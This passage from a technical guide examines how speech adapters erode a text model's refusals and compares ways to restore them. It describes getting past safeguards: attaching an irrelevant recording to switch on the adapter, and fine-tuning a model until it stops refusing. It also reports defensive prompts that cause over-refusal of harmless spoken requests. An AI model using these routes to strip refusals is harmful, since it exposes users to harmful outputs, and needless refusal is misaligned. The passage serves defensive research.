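| Adapted layers | Qwen2-Audio (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-Omni (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 49.9% |
| All, rank 16 | 54.1% | 61.7% |
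| First quarter | 52.0% | 49.6% |
| Second quarter | 54.6% | 51.2% |
| Third quarter | 44.1% | 49.4% |
| Last quarter | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| All, rank 4 | 45.0% | 51.4% |

In Qwen2-Audio, adapting only the second quarter of the layers worked as well as adapting them all, while adapting only the first quarter scored about two points lower. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, adapting any single quarter gave almost no improvement. This may be partly because the adapter was smaller, since a rank-4 adapter with about as many weights, spread across all the layers, did little better.

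These figures are an imperfect guide to adapting a text backbone to speech for the first time, because both models already understood speech and Cho and colleagues put adapters in the audio encoder as well as the backbone. They also didn't test adapting the entire first half of the layers, which would be a natural compromise.

*AuRA* (Cheng, Shi et al., 2026) is the closest match to an early-layer recipe for a text backbone. It puts rank-256 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and leaves the weights of the other 24 layers unchanged. The adapted layers are trained to imitate the internal representations of Whisper's encoder, so the finished model can process speech without a separate encoder.

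On spoken questions from SD-QA, AuRA scored 48.75%, compared with 48.49% for the original text model given perfect transcripts. Adapting only one layer lowered AuRA's score to 47.20%, and adapting eight lowered it to 47.08%. With this method, not adapting the later layers did not reduce accuracy on spoken questions.

The result depended on the rank. At rank 128, the score was 45.31% with four adapted layers and 48.70% with 24, so the smaller adapter needed more layers. Cheng and colleagues report a single training run for most settings, so gaps of one or two points could be noise. They also caution that AuRA may miss emotion and tone, because it learns from a speech recogniser. A model that has to describe how someone sounds might need its adapters placed differently.

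AuRA's adapter covers only four layers, but by the same calculation as for Qwen2.5-7B above, it has about 92 million weights, more than twice as many as a rank-16 adapter on every matrix in all 28 layers. AuRA nearly matched the text model on factual questions, but Cheng and colleagues didn't count refusals, so it remains unknown whether concentrating so much change at the start of the backbone protects refusals.

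*LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) also examines which layers need adapting for speech, by training the lower layers' adapters while keeping the upper layers' adapters fixed. The fixed adapters came from Phi-4-Multimodal, which Microsoft had already trained on speech, so the experiment can't show that a builder could leave the upper layers of an ordinary text model unadapted.

Studies of speech recognisers suggest that builders shouldn't copy adapter placement from one model to another. In *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), adapting only the upper encoder layers was the best choice for Qwen3-ASR on one collection of impaired speech and the worst for Whisper-small. On another collection, the upper layers were not the best choice for either model. How well a layer encoded phonemes did not reliably predict whether adapting it would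 help. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) also found that adapters in four layers of an encoder were enough for one task, while adapters in six layers were not enough for another.

### Picking a placement

For transcription or translation, adapters on the query and value matrices are a reasonable starting point. They have worked in published speech models, and they don't change the feed-forward weights that seem to account for most of the refusal behaviour. If accuracy is too low, the builder can add adapters to the other attention matrices and then to the feed-forward ones, counting refusals after each addition.

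For spoken question answering, adapters on every matrix in the first four to six layers are also worth trying, though they will probably need a higher rank than usual. The evidence for this approach comes mainly from AuRA, which has an unusual design. If speech accuracy is too low, the builder could extend the adapters to half the layers before trying all of them. A less restrictive option is to train the sensitive layers more slowly, as Wang and colleagues did to preserve text ability.

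These comparisons take less work with the refusal margin, which needs only the first token of each answer, so a builder can compute it for every checkpoint. But the margin can mislead when a speech model has begun to transcribe its input. Such a model might give nearly all its probability to the first word of the transcript, and the margin would then compare two kinds of opening that are both very unlikely. The builder should therefore record the total probability of the listed openings alongside the margin, and read the full answers whenever that total is low.

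## Limiting or undoing the loss after training

Because the adapter is separate from the backbone, a builder who finds refusal drift in a finished speech model can switch the adapter off for some requests, reduce its strength or correct its weights before considering retraining. Some released speech models already use the first method. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from tests that didn't count refusals or didn't use speech.

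### Switching the adapter off

If the backbone's weights stayed frozen during speech training, a request without audio can skip the adapter. The model then does the same calculation as the original text model, so it refuses typed requests exactly as before, and its speech ability is unchanged.

Granite-speech and Phi-4-Multimodal both work this way. Granite-speech runs its encoder, connector and adapter only when the prompt contains an audio marker and an audio file. Phi-4-Multimodal has separate adapters for images and speech, and Microsoft says the model's performance on text-only input is unchanged.

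Microsoft's safety tests fit that claim. GPT-4o simulated hostile typed conversations with Phi-4-Multimodal and with its text backbone, Phi-4-Mini. On average, 4% of the multimodal model's answers contained harmful content, compared with 3.75% of the backbone's. With known jailbreaks placed before the requests, the rates were 2.25% and 1.25%. If the typed requests did skip the adapters, both models ran on the same weights, and these gaps come from chance differences between the conversations.

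Spoken requests can't skip the adapter so easily, because it helps the backbone interpret the audio. Saon and colleagues therefore use two passes. In the first, Granite-speech transcribes the recording with the adapter on. In the second, the backbone receives the transcript as a typed prompt with the adapter off, so a harmful spoken request reaches the original weights as text. Both passes use the same copy of the backbone, so they need little extra memory, but the user waits while the model generates text twice. The transcript also omits the speaker's tone of voice, as in any cascade.

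Saon and colleagues suggest saving time by reusing attention keys and values from earlier calculations. But Granite-speech's adapter changes the value matrices, so reusing values stored during the first pass would carry the adapter's effects into the second, which would no longer match the original model exactly.

The switch also turns the adapter on for any audio, so someone can activate it by typing a harmful request and attaching an irrelevant recording. Saon and colleagues tested this by pairing harmful typed instructions with quiet noise and then with speech. The model repeated each instruction word for word and, in the second test, then transcribed the recording. They conclude that it keeps the strong refusal behaviour of the text model, but it repeated the requests rather than refusing them. This looks more like task over-fitting, since the adapter learned only transcription and translation.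 An adapter with broader training might let the model answer such requests.

An adapter can also be switched on at only some positions in a sequence. *Late Breaking Results* (2026) describes a robot-control model with two rank-16 adapters in each layer of its backbone, one active only at audio positions and the other only at text and action positions. This design was meant to stop the model from over-fitting to the voices in its training data.

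The builder of a speech model could train only the adapter applied at audio positions. The original weights would then process the typed instruction and generate the whole answer, though the answer would still depend on audio representations that the adapter had changed. This might preserve more refusals of spoken requests, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Turning the adapter down

Reducing the scaling factor needs no training, only a round of tests at each setting. In the earlier toy case, halving the factor would raise the refusal signal from 3 to 4.5, above the threshold of 4, so the model would refuse again. Halving SALMONN's factor restored much of its ability to follow instructions but made its transcription somewhat worse. No published study appears to have counted a speech model's refusals at different settings.

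*Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison of remedies. The team turned an 11-billion-weight Llama model into one that both understands and produces speech. An encoder turns sound into a sequence of codes, and the team added 10,000 such codes to Llama's vocabulary instead of using a connector. Training had three stages: transcription, speech generation and spoken question answering. The adapter had rank 64 and an α of 16, which gives a scaling factor of 0.25.

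They compared three remedies:

- **A lower scaling factor.** They reduced α from 16 to 15 or 14 after training.
- **Merging.** They averaged the final weights with those of the original model and the two earlier stages. They also tried two more elaborate merging methods.
- **Replay.** At each stage, they mixed in random examples from every earlier dataset. Each earlier dataset contributed only 0.5% as many examples as the current one. As a stand-in for Llama's original training data, they used typed instructions and answers generated by a related Llama model.

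The table gives accuracy on Llama Questions, a general-knowledge test, and the share of typed instructions that the model followed on a separate benchmark.

| Remedy | Typed questions | Spoken questions, text answers | Typed instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0% | – | 77.1% |
| None | 14.3% | 7.3% | 20.1% |
| α reduced to 14 | 16.0% | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| Simple merge | 19.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% |
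| Replay | 66.3% | 50.3% | 57.9% |
| Replay, α reduced to 14 | 68.7% | 50.7% | 60.6% |
| Replay, simple merge | 68.0% | 44.7% | 61.3% |

Replay worked far better than reducing α or merging weights, and it improved spoken answers as well as typed ones. But the comparison puts the alternatives at a disadvantage, because Hsiao and colleagues tried only mild versions of them. They reduced α from 16 to 14, a cut of 12.5%, compared with 50% for SALMONN. Their simple merge gave the final weights 90% of the total and the original weights 2%.

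They had also fully trained the embeddings, the output layer and the last five self-attention layers. Lowering α left those changes at full strength, so the results don't rule out a larger reduction in forgetting in a model where an adapter is the only change to the backbone. Most of the forgetting happened while the model was learning to generate speech, a stage that models with text-only output don't need.

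Replay also requires retraining, so it takes the most work of the three for someone with a finished adapter. Hsiao and colleagues did not count refusals, and replaying everyday instructions might not protect them, since training on such instructions can weaken refusals in text models. A builder would do better to also replay harmful requests paired with the original backbone's own refusals.

### Safe LoRA: projecting the update

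Turning an adapter down weakens useful and harmful changes alike. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to remove only the part of the update that endangers refusals. Their method needs two versions of the backbone, one aligned (trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests) and one unaligned. These are usually the chat and base versions that the developer has released. If Δ*W* is the adapter's whole update to one matrix, (α/*r*)*BA*, the procedure for that matrix is:

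1. **Find what alignment changed.** Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: *V* = *W*(aligned) − *W*(unaligned).
2. **Build a projection.** The exact formula is *Ĉ* = *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ. Multiplying an update by *Ĉ* keeps only the outputs that lie in directions *V* can produce.
3. **Measure how much the projection changes the update.** The measure is the cosine similarity between Δ*W* and *Ĉ*Δ*W*, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
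4. **Replace the update if the similarity is low.** Below a threshold τ, the projected update takes the place of the original. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

The exact formula has a weakness. If *V* is square and has full rank, *Ĉ* is the identity matrix and the projection does nothing. Hsu and colleagues report that it did reduce harmfulness, so their *V* presumably had less than full rank, or rounding errors affected the inversion. They prefer a faster approximation,

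*C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖

where ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It took 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact version, and gave slightly better results.

The approximation also rescales the update. Suppose a layer has two outputs and alignment changed only the first, so that *V* has a single non-zero entry of 0.5. Then *C* multiplies the first output by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the second by zero. An update that adds 1 to the first output and 3 to the second becomes 0.5 and 0. The similarity between the original and rescaled updates is 0.32, below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so Safe LoRA would replace the original. A true projection would have kept the first output's change at 1. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come simply from weakening the adapter in some layers.

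Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. After training on the harmless Alpaca dataset, the model gave no stock refusal phrase in 86.67% of its answers to harmful requests. Safe LoRA reduced this to 6.67%, and the model's conversation score rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. All the rates in that comparison are multiples of 1/30, so the test may have used only 30 requests. Even so, a fall from 26 to 2 would be far too large to be due to chance.

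With another harmless dataset, this one of dialogue summaries, the rate fell from 9.70% to 3.94% and the summaries were no worse. The method replaced only seven of the adapter's updates, about 11% of them. There was little to repair in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the rate went from 7.27% to 6.97% and summary quality fell slightly.

Safe LoRA treats updates outside the directions of *V* as the dangerous ones, but updates within those directions can also be dangerous. An update equal to −*V* lies entirely within them and would undo alignment completely, yet the exact projection would leave it untouched. The method can work only if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't weaken refusals in this way, and nobody appears to have checked this for speech training.

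### SaLoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA

*SaLoRA* takes almost the opposite approach. Instead of keeping the update within the directions that alignment used, Li and colleagues keep it out of the directions that matter for refusals. They run about 300 harmful prompts, with safe answers, through the original model and find the 32 strongest directions in each adapted layer's output. If these are the columns of a matrix *U*, a fixed module

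*C* = *I* − *UU*ᵀ

removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds. In the toy case, if the refusal direction is among the 32, the adapter can no longer shift the refusal signal at that layer.

This method needs no unaligned model, but the module must be in place during training. Li and colleagues also start the adapter from weights fitted to the new task, because the module otherwise makes training less effective. The method adds little overhead, about seven minutes of preparation for a three-hour run and twice the storage for the adapter. A builder could instead multiply a finished adapter by the same module, but the adapter would not have adjusted to it during training, and Li and colleagues did not test this.

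*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPLoRA, which removes suspect parts of the adapter altogether. It computes the distance between each update and its projection, ‖Δ*W* − *Ĉ*Δ*W*‖, and deletes the ten updates with the largest distances. It rescales the distances first, but does so identically for every update, so the ranking doesn't change. Large updates tend to have large distances, so SPLoRA will often delete the updates that changed the backbone most. Deleting 15 or 20 updates worked slightly less well than deleting ten.

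Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the suspect parts instead of deleting them. They also use *V* to find the main directions of alignment, but on the input side of each matrix as well as the output side. This splits an update into four blocks, according to whether its inputs and outputs lie inside those directions. The block with both inside stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

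γ = 1 / (1 + *E*/*E*₀)

where *E* is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and *E*₀ is the energy of the untouched block plus 5% of the total.

For example, suppose the untouched block has an energy of 10 and the other three have 20, 30 and 40. Then *E*₀ is 10 + 5 = 15, and those three blocks keep about 43%, 33% and 27% of their strength. If the whole update fell in one of the suspect blocks, it would keep less than 5% of its strength. The last step converts the result back into an adapter of the original rank. The method doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still needs both versions of the backbone.

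The table compares the four methods. Its figures are the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse, except in the tests by Li and colleagues, where they are the share of answers a classifier judged harmful.

| Study and training data | Model | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | SPLoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.67% | 6.67% | – | – | – |
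| Li and colleagues, Alpaca, rank 16 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, Alpaca, rank 16 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% | – | – |
| Ao and colleagues, Alpaca | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.23% | 7.43% | – | 4.61% | – |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, 5% harmful | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.58% | 62.12% | 40.58% | 52.31% | 1.73% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, 5% harmful | Gemma-3-4B-it | 48.85% | 4.04% | 54.62% | 50.19% | 1.35% |

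Each team's method did best in that team's own tests, which is a reason for caution about all of them. Safe LoRA's results varied most. With the same threshold, it worked well on Gemma but not at all on the smaller Llama. Li and colleagues also describe it as unstable and dependent on its settings.

CSULoRA has the best figures in the only comparison of all four, and it kept more than half of the small Llama's gain in instruction following from training. But Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained on a mixture in which one example in 20 was harmful, because they found the effect of harmless data inconsistent. They used a single training seed and the default settings for most of the rival methods. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that could not distinguish a harmful answer from an irrelevant one.

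Li and colleagues also trained ordinary adapters at rank 32. The harmful-answer rate rose to 31.7% for Llama-2-7B-Chat but fell to 8.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the higher rank was not consistently worse.

### Two obstacles for speech models

Nobody appears to have tested any of the four methods on a speech model, and there are reasons to expect them to work less well there.

Three of these methods depend on *V* reflecting safety training. SALMONN's backbone, Vicuna, had no safety training, so the difference between Vicuna and LLaMA mostly reflects training in conversation. Projecting SALMONN's adapter onto that difference might make the model more talkative without making it refuse more. SaLoRA doesn't need the base model, but it needs a backbone that already has refusals to protect.

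Newer backbones such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are better candidates, because they have safety training and a published base version. But *V* contains everything the model learned between the two versions, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues caution that it is only a proxy for safety. If the developer has not released the base version, a builder can make a substitute. Hsu and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the aligned model on a few harmful examples until it stopped refusing, and the results were very close to those with the real base model.

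The other obstacle is that these methods may remove the part of the adapter that lets the backbone process sound. *V* comes from text training, which never involved the connector's vectors. A speech adapter has to respond to those vectors, so much of its useful work may lie outside the directions of *V*, where Safe LoRA and SPLoRA would flag it as a safety risk. CSULoRA could do even more damage, because it also shrinks responses to unfamiliar inputs. The published tests used text tasks such as summarising and following instructions, so they could not have revealed this problem.

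With its adapter almost off, SALMONN still transcribed most words but stopped identifying speakers' gender correctly. A correction that removed much of a speech adapter might do similar damage. The builder could then freeze the corrected adapter and retrain only the connector. This would not affect refusals of typed requests, but it could change refusals of spoken ones, so the builder would have to count those again.

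### What to do about a finished adapter

The steps below are ordered from least to most effort. After each one, the builder should repeat the speech tests and count how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests, both typed and spoken. The builder should stop once the results are acceptable.

1. **Confirm the cause.** Repeat the typed requests with the adapter off. If refusals don't return, correcting the adapter won't be enough. If the team merged the adapter and lost the file, subtracting the original backbone's weights recovers the update.
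2. **Bypass the adapter for text.** This fully restores typed refusals if the backbone stayed frozen. For spoken requests, use two passes if the product can tolerate the delay and doesn't need tone of voice.
3. **Add a system prompt as a stopgap.** A prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests worked well for Roh and colleagues, but it can make a model refuse too much. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, tried a defensive prompt on Qwen2-Audio. Refusals of harmful spoken requests rose from 62% to 90%, but refusals of similar-sounding harmless ones rose from 21.6% to 63.6%. They propose steering the model's activations towards refusal instead, which also needs no retraining.
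4. **Turn the adapter down.** Try 90%, 75% and 50% of the original scaling factor. If refusals recover before speech accuracy falls too far, no further change may be necessary.
5. **Correct the weights.** If the backbone had real safety training and both versions are available, try CSULoRA first and then Safe LoRA at several thresholds. Compare each corrected adapter with one that is simply turned down to the same speech accuracy. If the corrected adapter doesn't preserve more refusals, the simpler remedy is preferable.
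6. **Retrain.** Replay typed instructions together with harmful requests and the backbone's own refusals, and add spoken versions of those requests. Microsoft included audio safety data when it trained Phi-4-Multimodal's speech adapter. The builder can also leave out the clips closest to harmful requests or train with SaLoRA's fixed module.
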